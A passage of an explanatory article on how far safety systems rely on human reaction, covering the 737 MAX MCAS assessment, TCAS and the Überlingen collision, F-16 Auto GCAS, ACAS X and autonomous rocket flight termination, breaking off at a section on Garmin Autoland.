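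Both Lion Air crews reacted to the force on the column within about three seconds but took minutes to understand its cause, or never did. The crew of flight 610 had more than nine minutes between the first activation of the automatic trim system (MCAS) and the crash. Boeing's assessment covered pilots' first physical reaction but not the time they needed to diagnose the problem, and the alerts made diagnosis harder. The noise of the shaking column may have drowned out the sound of the trim wheel. The stabiliser also stopped and started, whereas pilots expect a runaway stabiliser to keep moving.

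Boeing and KNKT differ on whether a missing alert mattered. The MAX should have displayed the alert when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but a software error limited it to aircraft with an optional indicator. About 20% of airlines had bought the indicator, but Lion Air had not. Boeing found the error in 2017 and concluded that it did not affect safety, and a Boeing review board reached the same conclusion after the first crash. KNKT found that the missing alert made the fault harder for pilots and maintenance staff to diagnose.

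Boeing's assessment treated the cutout switches as available but not required. KNKT called this incorrect, because the crew on the flight from Bali could stop the activations only by using the switches. The captain of flight 610 did keep control for five minutes by trimming alone, which fits Boeing's claim. But the claim depends on a pilot making a nearly full correction after every activation for the rest of the flight. KNKT also criticised Lion Air and its maintenance company, partly for poor handling of repeated faults, so Boeing's assumption about how pilots would react was only one of several causes.

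### The same fault without credit for the pilot

KNKT estimated that a sensor would fail about once per million hours of use. By the first crash, the worldwide MAX fleet had flown roughly 500,000 hours with two sensors on each aircraft, and one sensor had failed. Because MCAS read one sensor at a time, it would receive a false reading about once in a million flight hours.

The estimate is based on a single event. Boeing reported 25 false or genuine activations of the column shaker across all 737s in more than 240 million flight hours, or about one per 10 million hours. Most were caused by sensor failures. As an illustration, the table applies both rates to three assumptions about the crew.

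| Assumed response | Category | Limit per flight hour | Fault once in 1 million hours | Fault once in 10 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots correct the trim promptly | Major | 1 in 100,000 | Meets the limit | Meets the limit |
| Pilots are too overloaded to rely on | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 10 times too frequent | About at the limit |
| Pilots do not recover | Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 1,000 times too frequent | 100 times too frequent |

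The sensor is equally reliable in every row. With full credit for the pilots' reaction, a single sensor passes easily at either estimated failure rate. KNKT argued that the failure should have been classified as hazardous, in which case whether the sensor passes depends on which estimate is right. With no credit for the pilots, it fails at both rates.

An analyst could also give the pilots partial credit. If false activations occur at a rate $f$ and crews fail to recover with probability $p$, the rate of crashes is $f \times p$. With $f$ at one in a million, meeting the catastrophic limit would require:

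$$p \leq \frac{10^{-9}}{10^{-6}} = \frac{1}{1000}$$

Crews would have to recover at least 999 times out of 1,000. Two of the three crews described here failed to recover. Three flights are too few to establish a rate, and other crews may have coped without reporting it. But if the true chance of failure were one in 1,000, the chance of two or more failures in three flights would be only about three in a million.

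A second sensor would reduce the need to rely on the pilots' reaction. If MCAS stayed off unless both sensors agreed, and each sensor failed independently once in a million hours, both would be wrong in the same hour about once in a trillion hours. A shared cause, such as the same calibration error on both sensors, would make this far more likely, but a bad repair to one sensor could no longer trigger MCAS on its own.

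### What changed after the crashes

The FAA grounded the MAX after the Ethiopian crash. Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it compares both angle-of-attack sensors, activates only once each time the angle rises too high, and leaves pilots able to overcome it with the control column alone. The FAA allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020.

The inquiries also criticised the approval process for the first design. Boeing said that it used the same assumptions about pilots on all its models, and the NTSB accepted that these assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. But Robert Sumwalt, then chairman of the NTSB, said that the pilots in both accidents had responded differently from what Boeing and the FAA expected. Boeing had told the FAA's flight-test staff about the increase to 2.5 degrees but had not updated the stabiliser's safety assessment, so the FAA's flight-control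 specialists may not have known about the increase. KNKT concluded that Boeing had not submitted required documents and that the FAA had not supervised Boeing closely enough.

The weakness was known by 2002, when a joint study by the FAA and industry, cited by the NTSB, found that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. The NTSB asked the FAA to develop validated methods of testing assumptions about pilots and to write those methods into its rules. It also wanted manufacturers of all large aircraft to consider every alert that might accompany a failure, and wanted cockpit systems to direct pilots to the most urgent action when several alerts sound at once.

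In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which directed the FAA to require realistic pilot response times in safety assessments of significant design changes. In 2024 the FAA revised rule 25.1309, which now states that no single failure may cause a catastrophic outcome. But whether a failure is considered catastrophic still depends on how assessors expect the crew to respond.

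Aviation authorities asked two committees of SAE International, an engineering standards body, to address that question. S-18 writes standards for aircraft development and safety assessment, and G-10 deals with human factors. S-18's current standard requires analysts to describe how they expect the crew to respond to each failure. But Neogi and colleagues found no established industry guidance on how to check that description or what evidence should support it, and manufacturers follow their own internal processes.

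By May 2025, a subcommittee, S-18H, had begun drafting reports on how safety analysts and human-factors specialists should work together, starting with the hazard analyses that set a failure's category. Neogi and colleagues expect electric air taxis to make the problem harder, because they divide tasks between pilot and machine in new ways. Designers of these aircraft will have less experience to draw on and need simulator studies and other new evidence to show what a pilot will do.

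## Collision avoidance that advises the pilot or takes control

Designers of collision avoidance equipment also have to decide how far to rely on a pilot's reaction. When the equipment detects a danger, the aircraft may be half a minute from hitting another aircraft, or a few seconds from hitting the ground. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on airliners announces a climb or descent, and the pilot, who is in the loop, flies it. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter flies the recovery itself, with the pilot on the loop.

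### How TCAS coordinates two aircraft

About once a second, a TCAS unit sends a radio query to the transponders of nearby aircraft. It works out their distance from the delay in the reply, which also contains their altitude. Dividing the distance $r$ by the closing speed $v_c$ gives an estimate of the time to closest approach:

$$\tau = \frac{r}{v_c}$$

Two airliners 17.5 kilometres apart and closing at 500 metres a second have a $\tau$ of 35 seconds, which is roughly when TCAS intervenes at cruising altitude. Aircraft that converge very slowly can get dangerously close while $\tau$ is still long, so TCAS also uses a minimum distance. A 2024 FAA presentation describes a second test, based on the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude or, if they are flying level, on the vertical gap between them. When an encounter meets both tests, TCAS issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction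 such as "climb" or "descend". An earlier *traffic advisory* usually prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft.

The unit chooses a direction by predicting the result of a climb and of a descent, assuming the pilot responds within about five seconds. It looks for enough vertical separation, preferably without crossing the other aircraft's altitude. If both aircraft have TCAS, the units exchange their choices by data link. Once one has selected a climb, the other can select only a manoeuvre that passes below. If both select the same direction at once, the unit with the higher transponder address switches.

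This coordination makes each crew's safety depend on whether the other crew follows its advisory. Suppose two aircraft are level at the same altitude, 35 seconds from meeting, and their pilots take five seconds to respond. A typical advisory calls for a climb or descent of 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second, so each aircraft moves about 750 feet in the remaining 30 seconds. If both crews comply, the aircraft pass 1,500 feet apart vertically. If one stays level, they pass 750 feet apart. If one crew flies at that rate in the direction opposite to its advisory, both aircraft move the same way and the vertical separation is zero.

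### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 and a DHL Boeing 757 were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, working alone at two workstations, noticed the conflict late. The table follows the timeline in the German accident report, the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
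|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 43 | Controller orders a descent | |
| 36 | TCAS announces "climb"; crew begins to descend | TCAS announces "descend"; crew complies |
| 29 | Controller repeats the order; crew acknowledges | |
| 22 | | TCAS announces "increase descent" |
| 13 | | Crew reports "TCAS descent" by radio |
| 8 | TCAS announces "increase climb" | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

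The controller's first order included the words "expedite, I have crossing traffic", according to AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008). The BFU's transcript shows that one Tupolev pilot pointed out that TCAS said "climb", another replied that the controller was guiding them down, and the first asked, "Descend?" The crew continued down, and all 71 people on the two aircraft died.

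The Boeing crew followed their TCAS advisory, which took them into the path of an aircraft whose crew had followed the controller's instruction to descend. That descent would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing had stayed level. The controller did not know about either crew's advisory because TCAS did not send them to his display and he missed the Boeing crew's radio report.

The rules did not make clear which instruction the Tupolev crew should follow. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the BFU found international regulations ambiguous and that national regulators and manufacturers interpreted them differently. According to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, the TCAS pilot's guide called the system a "back-up" to air traffic control, which a pilot could reasonably take to mean that the controller's instructions took priority.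 The BFU concluded that the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had obeyed TCAS. It also criticised the Swiss control company Skyguide for its training and safety management.

Japanese investigators had just examined a near-collision from 2001 in which one of two Japan Airlines crews had also followed a controller instead of TCAS. Investigators in both cases asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) to settle which instruction crews should follow. In November 2003, according to MiGFlug, ICAO amended its regulations so that a resolution advisory takes precedence over a controller's instruction. TCAS should take precedence in the last half-minute because it updates faster than the controller's radar and coordinates directly with the other aircraft, but the rule helps only if both crews follow it.

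TCAS can reverse an advisory during an encounter, changing "climb" to "descend", but European analysts found this logic weak when one aircraft ignored its advisory. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) reports that it helped the FAA evaluate a revision proposed in 2004. The revised logic became part of TCAS version 7.1, which the FAA says improves reversals when both aircraft are climbing or both are descending. Version 7.1 also replaced the advisory "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off". Many pilots had responded to the old wording by increasing their vertical speed when they should have reduced it, according to *TCAS II version 7.1*, an article in the aviation safety reference SKYbrary.

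### How often pilots follow an advisory

Pilots still often fail to follow TCAS advisories. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), of the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, used radar recordings covering nine million flight hours in the busiest part of European airspace to compare advisories with the movements that followed. Their summary, *What's Going On Up There?*, classified only 38% of advisories as followed. In 58% of cases, the aircraft moved the opposite way or the pilots did not follow the advisory. Compliance was much better 12 seconds after the advisory, but pilots were still flying almost a third of advisories incorrectly. Twelve seconds is about a third of the warning time at cruising altitude.

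IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the international federations of pilots and controllers, reports that pilots moved opposite to the advisory in 34% of all cases. For plain "climb" and "descend" advisories, FlightGlobal reports that opposite reactions reached 22% and that about half of pilots did not achieve the required vertical speed. Compliance with these advisories never exceeded 30%, however long they lasted.

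TCAS issues many advisories to aircraft that would have missed each other anyway, for instance when one is climbing fast but is about to level off below the other. The figures therefore don't mean that 62% of advisories led to danger. EUROCONTROL said the study was not well suited to measuring the effect on safety. The study also did not examine why pilots failed to comply.

FAA guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation suggests that crews may hesitate to depart from a controller's clearance or fear later scrutiny. It warns that a crew that does not respond to an advisory "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation".

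Compliance rates also depend on how compliance is measured. In the simulator study *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, Pritchett and Fleming (2013) found that pilots complied for an average of 96.6% of the time an advisory was active, but complied fully in only 68% of runs. A training programme improved compliance, but changes to the traffic display made no significant difference. An automatic response increased full compliance but greatly reduced the share of time in compliance during crossing climbs, in which the aircraft climbs through the other aircraft's altitude.

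Airbus offers an option called AP/FD TCAS, named after the autopilot and the flight director, which displays steering cues. When TCAS advises a climb or descent, the autopilot flies it if engaged; otherwise, the flight director guides the pilot through it. According to 50 Sky Shades, Airbus fitted the system to its A380 and A350 partly out of concern that pilots would react too slowly or incorrectly. With the autopilot on, the pilot moves from flying the manoeuvre (in the loop) to supervising it (on the loop), and can override it by disconnecting the autopilot.

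A second Airbus function is designed to prevent unnecessary advisories. If a traffic advisory sounds as the aircraft nears its assigned altitude, the autopilot reduces the climb or descent rate earlier than usual, so TCAS is less likely to predict a conflict. With fewer unnecessary advisories, pilots might also trust the remaining ones more.

### Recovery at the last moment

TCAS works with two aircraft, usually with a conscious crew in each, while Auto GCAS deals with a single aircraft whose pilot may be disoriented or absorbed in a target. The pilot may also be unconscious from the force of a turn and unable to respond to a warning. Pilots in these states often fly a working aircraft into the ground, an accident called controlled flight into terrain. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents, citing US Air Force statistics.

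The Air Force had a working system in the early 1990s but halted the programme. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* reports that Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician who reviewed that decision in 2003, found that the supporting study had counted accidents without relating them to hours flown. After adding the hours, Mapes concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots who reacted too slowly or were incapacitated. Auto GCAS entered service on the F-16 in late 2014.

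Auto GCAS combines the aircraft's position, speed and attitude with a digital map of the terrain. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if a recovery began at that moment. The system intervenes only when that path would barely clear the ground. It then rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot.

A simplified calculation shows how late this can be. An aircraft diving at speed $v$ and angle $\gamma$ loses height while it rolls upright and again while it pulls out. With a roll time $t_{\text{roll}}$ and a pull of $n$ times gravity, the lowest height at which a recovery still works is roughly:

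$$h_{\text{last}} = v\,t_{\text{roll}}\sin\gamma + \frac{v^2}{(n-1)g}(1-\cos\gamma)$$

An aircraft in a 45-degree dive at 250 metres a second loses about 265 metres of height during a 1.5-second roll and another 465 metres during a 5 g pull-out. The recovery must therefore start by about 730 metres above flat ground, plus whatever buffer the designers add for errors.

A student pilot in Arizona needed such a recovery in 2016, after losing consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. His instructor, flying another F-16, could only call "Two recover" over the radio. Auto GCAS began the recovery at 8,760 feet and 652 knots, according to Fighter Sweep, and Shapiro reports that the aircraft descended below 4,400 feet before it climbed away. The student regained consciousness after the recovery had begun and pulled harder on the stick.

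### Why the pilot cannot give consent first

Suppose that Auto GCAS needed the pilot's agreement before acting, and that a pilot took three seconds to notice the request, judge it and answer. The aircraft in the calculation is losing about 177 metres of height a second, so the request would have to appear at about 1,260 metres, 530 metres above the height at which the automatic recovery starts. A pilot who planned to pull out of a ground attack at 900 metres would get the request on every attack. A system that starts its recovery at 730 metres without asking would not activate, because the pilot would pull out about a second before the aircraft reached that height.

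*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) explains that Auto GCAS was meant to manoeuvre only after the point at which a human pilot would have done so. This late trigger reduces false alarms, because nearly all competent pilots who intend to recover will already have done so. It also leaves no time for the pilot to agree to the manoeuvre. An unconscious pilot could not answer anyway, so if the system treated silence as refusal, it would not protect the pilots who most needed it.

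Shapiro writes that Auto GCAS prompts the pilot to evade before it takes control. The prompt is a warning rather than a request for consent, since the recovery goes ahead if the pilot does nothing.

The designers ranked their requirements in this order:

1. *Do no harm.* The system must not put the pilot or aircraft in danger, exceed their limits or cause a loss of control.
2. *Do not interfere.* It must let the pilot fly low, attack ground targets, manoeuvre in combat and fly in close formation.
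3. *Prevent collisions.* It must manoeuvre the aircraft away from the ground.

Auto GCAS ranks avoiding collisions last among its requirements, so the others take precedence when they conflict with it. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), the system must not start a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed or at an excessive angle of attack, and it must stay inactive if a subsystem it depends on has failed. The designers accept that the aircraft may hit the ground in these conditions because an automatic pull-up might also cause an accident. MCAS, by contrast, kept moving the stabiliser in response to a faulty sensor.

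The pilot can interrupt an Auto GCAS recovery, start one manually, choose the level of protection or turn the system off. The override mainly protects against an unwanted pull-up. If Auto GCAS fails to activate when it should, the pilot has to notice the ground without its help, and by the time the failure is evident, recovery may be impossible. Late activation also leaves little room for error in the terrain map or the predicted roll rate. The requirements therefore call for terrain data accurate enough to be safe without causing false activations.

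Pilots seem to accept this arrangement. Fighter Sweep's writer interviewed current and former F-16 pilots and had yet to meet one who disliked the system, though the sample was informal. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) cautions that premature activations can disrupt pilots' work and erode their trust. A pilot who expects premature activations can switch the system off, so a needless recovery may also lead to deaths on later flights.

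### Saves and limits

*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's latest count is 12 F-16s and at least 13 pilots. The head of its Israeli subsidiary repeated that figure when announcing a sale to Israel, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The pilots presumably outnumber the aircraft because some F-16s have two seats.

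Flight recordings make these saves easier to confirm than most rescues by human crews. The count does not include unwanted activations or crashes that the system failed to prevent. AFRL also claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 accidents of this type, but that figure is the system's claimed potential, not a measured result.

Before the system entered service, test crews recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. If those recoveries were independent and representative, the true failure rate was probably below about one in 550, at 95% confidence. The tests are good evidence that the recovery works once triggered, but weaker evidence of how often the system would activate needlessly in ordinary flying.

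Huang Yang-te, a former Taiwanese F-16 instructor, told NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) that Auto GCAS also cannot act if the mission computer that supplies its data fails. He was discussing an F-16V lost off Taiwan in January 2026, whose pilot had reported a software anomaly and seemed disoriented. The aircraft did not have Auto GCAS, but Huang warned against assuming that the system would have saved it. *All F-16s to get ground collision avoidance systems* (Chin, 2026) reports that Taiwan had 139 such upgraded older F-16s without Auto GCAS. Their flight controls are partly analogue, which makes the system harder to install.

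Auto GCAS also does not prevent collisions between aircraft. Lockheed Martin and the US government have developed a combined system to prevent both ground and midair collisions, but AFRL says a gap in the data link between aircraft has delayed its introduction.

Light aircraft may get a civilian version. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, a report sponsored by the FAA, describe 53 test flights with NASA software connected to a commercially available autopilot and autothrottle. They found few nuisance activations, but 61 flight hours are too few to reveal rare faults. They propose assessing the system partly by its *risk ratio*, a measure already used for TCAS:

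$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{\text{unresolved collisions} + \text{induced collisions}}{\text{collisions without the system}}$$

Induced collisions are those the equipment causes. A hypothetical system that fails to prevent 5 of 100 expected collisions and causes 2 new ones has a risk ratio of 0.07 (7/100). Counting only the collisions it prevented would leave out the 2 it caused.

### ACAS X and drones without a pilot on board

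The FAA's successor to TCAS, ACAS X, includes versions for airliners and for large and small drones. Engineers replaced much of TCAS's fixed set of rules with a table that a computer calculates before any flight. They divide possible encounters into states, such as the aircraft's relative altitude and the time to closest approach, and assign costs to a near-collision, an alert and a reversal. The computer then works out the action with the lowest expected total cost in each state:

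$$a^*(s) = \arg\min_a \left[ c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,J(s') \right]$$

Here $c(s,a)$ is the immediate cost of action $a$ in state $s$, $P$ is the probability of each next state $s'$, and $J$ is the lowest expected cost from then on. Raising the cost of alerts reduces unnecessary manoeuvres but increases the risk of a late one. People choose this balance when they set the costs, long before the encounter.

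On a drone, the autopilot can carry out the chosen manoeuvre without waiting for the remote pilot. The pilot is on the loop if the link works and there is time to override the manoeuvre, and out of the loop if the link is down. Automatic execution removes the delay and the wrong turns that EUROCONTROL measured in human pilots. But the crew of the other aircraft may still ignore their TCAS advisory or do the opposite, and the drone's software has to allow for that.

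A standard for such equipment can set safety performance thresholds without prescribing ACAS X or any other design. The specification from ASTM (2023), an industry standards body, does this for drones that have to detect and avoid crewed aircraft. It requires the company that integrates the system to document its limits, such as a minimum altitude below which its traffic information is no longer valid. The specification does not cover drones colliding with each other or with terrain, obstacles or birds.

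## Rockets that destroy themselves without a human command

An F-16 pilot can interrupt an automatic recovery, but after liftoff nobody can stop a rocket's autonomous flight safety system from destroying the rocket. The system compares the flight with limits that people loaded beforehand and fires explosives if the rocket exceeds those limits. For decades an officer on the ground made this decision and sent the command by radio, but the autonomous system has no person in the loop.

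A stray rocket may be carrying tonnes of propellant towards a town. Splitting its tanks with explosives ends its thrust, so the debris falls short of the people the rocket would otherwise reach. The decision to destroy it has to come early, because the debris keeps travelling after the explosion.

### The officer at the console

The US Space Force runs two launch ranges, the Eastern Range in Florida and the Western Range in California. Under the launch safety instruction of Space Systems Command (2022), which oversees both, the person in charge is the mission flight control officer, better known by the older title of range safety officer. The officer watches a map that shows the rocket's position and its *instantaneous impact point*, which is where it would land if its thrust stopped at that moment. Destruct lines on the map mark how far the impact point may stray.

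The map uses data from at least two independent tracking sources and updates ten times a second. The data should generally reach the screen within 250 milliseconds. The officer also has camera views overlaid with a vertical reference line, reports from observers near the pad, and two timers to use as stopwatches.

Mission rules define when the officer should act. These cases include when valid data confirm that the impact point has crossed a destruct line, and when a rocket has crossed no line but is flying so erratically that the officer judges it too dangerous to continue. The rules also cover a rocket whose performance is unknown and which could reach a protected area. Under the instruction, the officer should combine the rules and the data with "sound judgment".

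The officer has a single task that lasts minutes, so the lapses of attention found in monitoring experiments are probably less of a problem than on a long flight. The limited time to respond is a bigger problem than inattention.

### The decision on board

An autonomous flight safety system runs on board the rocket, where it tracks the flight, applies the safety rules and issues the destruct command. *An Autonomous Flight Safety System*, by Bull and Lanzi, describes an early NASA version that had completed two development flights. It could replace the human-in-the-loop system or run in parallel with it. In the parallel setup, an officer could destroy a rocket that the computer had failed to destroy, but could not stop the computer from issuing the command.

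The system takes its position from more than one navigation source, typically satellite receivers and inertial sensors, which track movement by measuring acceleration and rotation. Several processors then check the flight against rules such as these:

- *Boundary rules* apply when the rocket or its impact point leaves a permitted corridor or enters a forbidden area.
- *Threshold rules* apply when a measured value, such as the angle of flight, passes a limit.
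- *Gate rules* check whether the rocket or its impact point has crossed a particular line, for instance before the rocket may continue towards orbit.
- *Green-time rules* limit how long the rocket may fly without valid tracking data.

Analysts set the green time by working out how quickly a rocket could go from normal flight to endangering a protected area. If the fastest such failure takes 15 seconds, a rocket that loses tracking has at most 15 seconds to regain it.

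People can intervene until liftoff. A government representative monitors the system during the countdown and can ask for a hold. After liftoff, ground staff follow the flight on a display meant for reporting and emergency response. For most launches, Space Systems Command considers it adequate if the display lags by up to five seconds and updates every 2.5 seconds. An officer could hardly use it to decide whether to destroy the rocket.

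### A rocket drifting towards a limit

An impact point can move much faster sideways than the rocket itself. Ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a rocket at height $h$ with upward speed $v_z$ would fall for this long after losing thrust:

$$T_{\text{fall}} = \frac{v_z + \sqrt{v_z^2 + 2gh}}{g}$$

Suppose a rocket is 20 kilometres up and climbing at 500 metres a second. If it broke up, its debris would take about 133 seconds to reach the ground. A steering fault then accelerates the rocket sideways at 5 metres per second squared. Each second adds 5 metres a second of sideways speed, which the debris would keep throughout its fall, so the impact point moves sideways at about 660 metres a second.

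The table compares the delays after the impact point reaches a limit. The officer's sampling interval and display delay come from Space Systems Command's figures, while the other values are illustrative assumptions.

| Step | Officer on the ground | System on board |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next position sample | 0.10 s | 0.10 s |
| Process and display the data, or check it against the rules | 0.25 s | 0.10 s |
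| Recognise the problem and decide | 3.00 s | No separate step |
| Send the command and fire | 0.20 s | 0.05 s |
| Total | 3.55 s | 0.25 s |
| Movement of the impact point | About 2,340 m | About 165 m |

Engineers must allow for such delays when they set the limits. The officer's destruct line would have to lie about 2.3 kilometres inside the boundary of the protected area, and the onboard limit only 165 metres inside it, each with the same extra allowance for scattered debris. The onboard system therefore gives the rocket 3.3 seconds longer to correct its course, so faster firing spares some rockets that would have recovered, as well as protecting the public.

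An officer who sees the drift developing may be ready to act when the impact point reaches the line, and could then need much less than three seconds. The onboard system's advantage is also smaller when a failure is slow. If the impact point were moving at 50 metres a second, it would travel only 165 metres in the extra 3.3 seconds the officer takes.

### Why the ranges changed over

The Space Force's stated reasons for automating flight termination concern running the launch ranges more than reaction time. Vandenberg Space Force Base's *Flight Termination System*, a web portal for launch companies, lists resilience, cost reduction and capacity.

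Powell (2019), in *Space Launch Automation and Integration*, cited estimates of more than 40 launches a year from the Eastern Range alone, which was more than its schedule could then handle. Boosters that fly back to land add to the load, because the range may have to support several vehicles at once. Radio destruct commands make this harder, because while one rocket's destruct receiver is on, the range may not transmit destruct commands for another operation unless the two frequencies are at least 4 megahertz apart.

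If an officer decides when to destroy a rocket, the range must be able to radio a destruct command throughout powered flight, in some missions until the rocket reaches orbit. Ground stations therefore have to cover that whole route. An onboard system can destroy the rocket without a signal from the ground, so the rocket can launch from a site without those stations or fly beyond their reach.

Some of the savings appear to come from looser requirements for ground equipment. For a launch with an officer, Space Systems Command requires the tracking system to have a 99.9% chance of avoiding total failure, demonstrated at 95% confidence. For an autonomous launch, the monitoring equipment needs only 97% reliability, because the decision to destroy the rocket no longer depends on it. Some of the cost moves to the rocket, which has to carry the processors and navigation sensors.

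A SpaceX Falcon 9 made the first operational launch with an autonomous termination system from Florida in February 2017. Vandenberg's portal gives 1 October 2025 as the deadline for users of both the Florida and Vandenberg ranges to switch, so autonomous termination was the rule at both by 2026. However, the ranges can adapt or waive safety requirements for individual programmes, so some rockets may not have switched.

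### Two opposite errors

A flight safety system can destroy a healthy rocket or fail to destroy a dangerous one. Designers can reduce either error by adding processors and choosing how many must agree before the explosives fire. In the following illustration, the processors fail independently, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of voting to destroy a healthy rocket and the same chance of failing to vote to destroy a dangerous one.

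| Votes needed to fire | Destroys a healthy rocket | Fails to destroy a dangerous rocket |
|---|---|---|
| One of one | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| One of two | About 1 in 500 | 1 in 1 million |
| Two of two | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 500 |
| Two of three | About 3 in 1 million | About 3 in 1 million |
| Three of four | About 4 in 1 billion | About 6 in 1 million |

With two processors, reducing one error increases the other. A third processor reduces both.

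Because most rockets stay on course, a processor with equal error rates would destroy healthy rockets more often than it would miss dangerous ones. If 20 rockets in 1,000 strayed, a single processor would be expected to destroy about one healthy rocket and would have a 2% chance of missing at least one of the 20. That may be an acceptable balance for an uncrewed launch, since a needless explosion destroys a rocket and its payload, while a missed rocket may kill people on the ground.

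Voting does not help when the processors share a fault. If an engineer enters a limit line in the wrong place, every processor will produce the same wrong answer. Voting also does not help if the explosives fail to break up the rocket.

### The delayed break-up of Starship

SpaceX first launched its Starship rocket with the Super Heavy booster on 20 April 2023, from Boca Chica, Texas. The rocket left its expected path, and the autonomous system issued a destruct command. Elon Musk said Starship then stayed in one piece for nearly a minute (Fortune, 2023).

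The FAA (2023), in its letter closing the investigation, placed the "unexpected delay" after the destruct system had activated, whereas Fortune described a delay in the destruct command itself. If the FAA is right, the onboard system made the decision as intended, but the explosives took too long to destroy the rocket. An officer who sent the same command to the same explosives would probably have faced the same delay. That delay, at a minute, was also far longer than the few seconds saved by removing the officer.

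SpaceX investigated the accident under FAA oversight, with NASA and the NTSB as observers. Its report listed 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the autonomous flight safety system. Others dealt with leaks and fires, the launch pad, design reviews and control of changes. The original licence covered one launch, so SpaceX had to apply for a modification and show that it had carried out the actions. The FAA also warned that it could take enforcement action if SpaceX departed from its application. According to SpaceNews, SpaceX said it had made the termination system more reliable.

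The FAA asked SpaceX to provide more evidence before the next flight that the onboard system would work. It did not ask the company to put an officer back in the loop.

### Rules written before launch

Two sets of requirements govern much of that evidence in the United States. The first is RCC 319, the *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard*, published by the Range Commanders Council, a body of US test ranges. Its 2025 edition includes a section on the autonomous termination unit. The second is Part 450 of the FAA's regulations, which covers licences for commercial launches and re-entries.

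Part 450 does not require every rocket to have a destruct system. According to the FAA's summary, an operator can protect the public from a severe accident by providing for *flight abort* (the regulatory term for ending a flight to limit the danger), by showing that the rocket is reliable enough, or by showing that expected casualties would stay below a threshold without any safety system. The casualty calculation assumes that the failure has happened, so an operator cannot meet the threshold merely by arguing that failure is unlikely.

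An operator that relies on flight abort has to define safety limits, abort rules and the point at which abort is no longer needed. The FAA's *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021) gives guidance on choosing measurements to monitor, preventing abnormal flight over populated areas, and aborting before the safety system itself fails. Operators have to settle these questions even when a person gives the command, but they have to settle them completely when a computer does.

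For government and test launches, the range's safety office turns the rules into a *mission data load*, the set of files that the rocket's processors use. Vandenberg's portal has a timeline and test cases for validating these files, and a comparison of the capabilities and known deficiencies of each release of the government's safety software. Engineers can simulate a rocket that never turns after liftoff, one that tumbles, or one whose navigation sources give conflicting data, and check that the rules produce the correct response. After the launch, analysts use the recorded data to verify that the system worked properly.

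The officer's rule on erratic flight is hard to automate. An officer can judge that something is badly wrong with a rocket that has crossed no line, but engineers have to express that judgement beforehand as limits on measurable quantities, such as how fast the rocket turns. If they leave out a kind of failure, the system may not destroy the rocket until it breaks some other limit. However, they can test a written limit against thousands of simulated flights, which nobody can do with an officer's judgement on launch day.

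For flight termination systems with a high required reliability, an appendix to the 2019 edition of RCC 319 typically covers the software in an autonomous unit. The standards still leave a gap for systems with a lower required reliability. Draft FAA guidance in the Federal Register (2025) offers a means of compliance for these systems but does not cover autonomous unit software.

### Rockets with people on board

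A needless explosion is far more serious when a rocket carries a crew. NASA (2023) pointed out in a technical bulletin that commercial self-destruct systems for uncrewed rockets guard mainly against a failure to fire, because their makers designed them to the launch range's requirements. These systems lack the usual protections of crewed systems against firing by accident, which could destroy the rocket before the escape system has carried the crew away.

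NASA therefore requires that no two faults together can set off the explosives if the explosion would directly kill the crew. In a design that relied on processors voting alone, requiring two votes out of three would not be enough, because two faulty processors could trigger the explosives. Requiring three votes out of four would meet the requirement, and the system would still destroy a dangerous rocket if one processor failed. But the processors would also need independent software and firing circuits, or a single fault could affect them all.

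NASA has since published best practices for certifying the software for crewed rockets. They draw on RCC 319, FAA launch rules, and NASA's own requirements for software and human rating (its certification that a spacecraft is fit to carry people).

The capsule also needs time to get clear before the explosion. A three-second delay would move the impact point in the earlier example almost another 2 kilometres. Designers would have to bring the limit inward by the same distance, leaving the rocket less room to recover before the system ended the flight.

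## Emergency automatic landing and airliners with one pilot at the controls

Pilot incapacitation is a pilot's inability to fly, which can result from fainting, illness or lack of oxygen. An airliner carries a second pilot who can take over, but a light aircraft may carry nobody else who can fly, so Garmin, a maker of cockpit electronics, developed a system that lands the aircraft automatically. Airliner manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone for part of the cruise while the other sleeps, which would expose large aircraft to the same hazard.

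### How Garmin Autoland works

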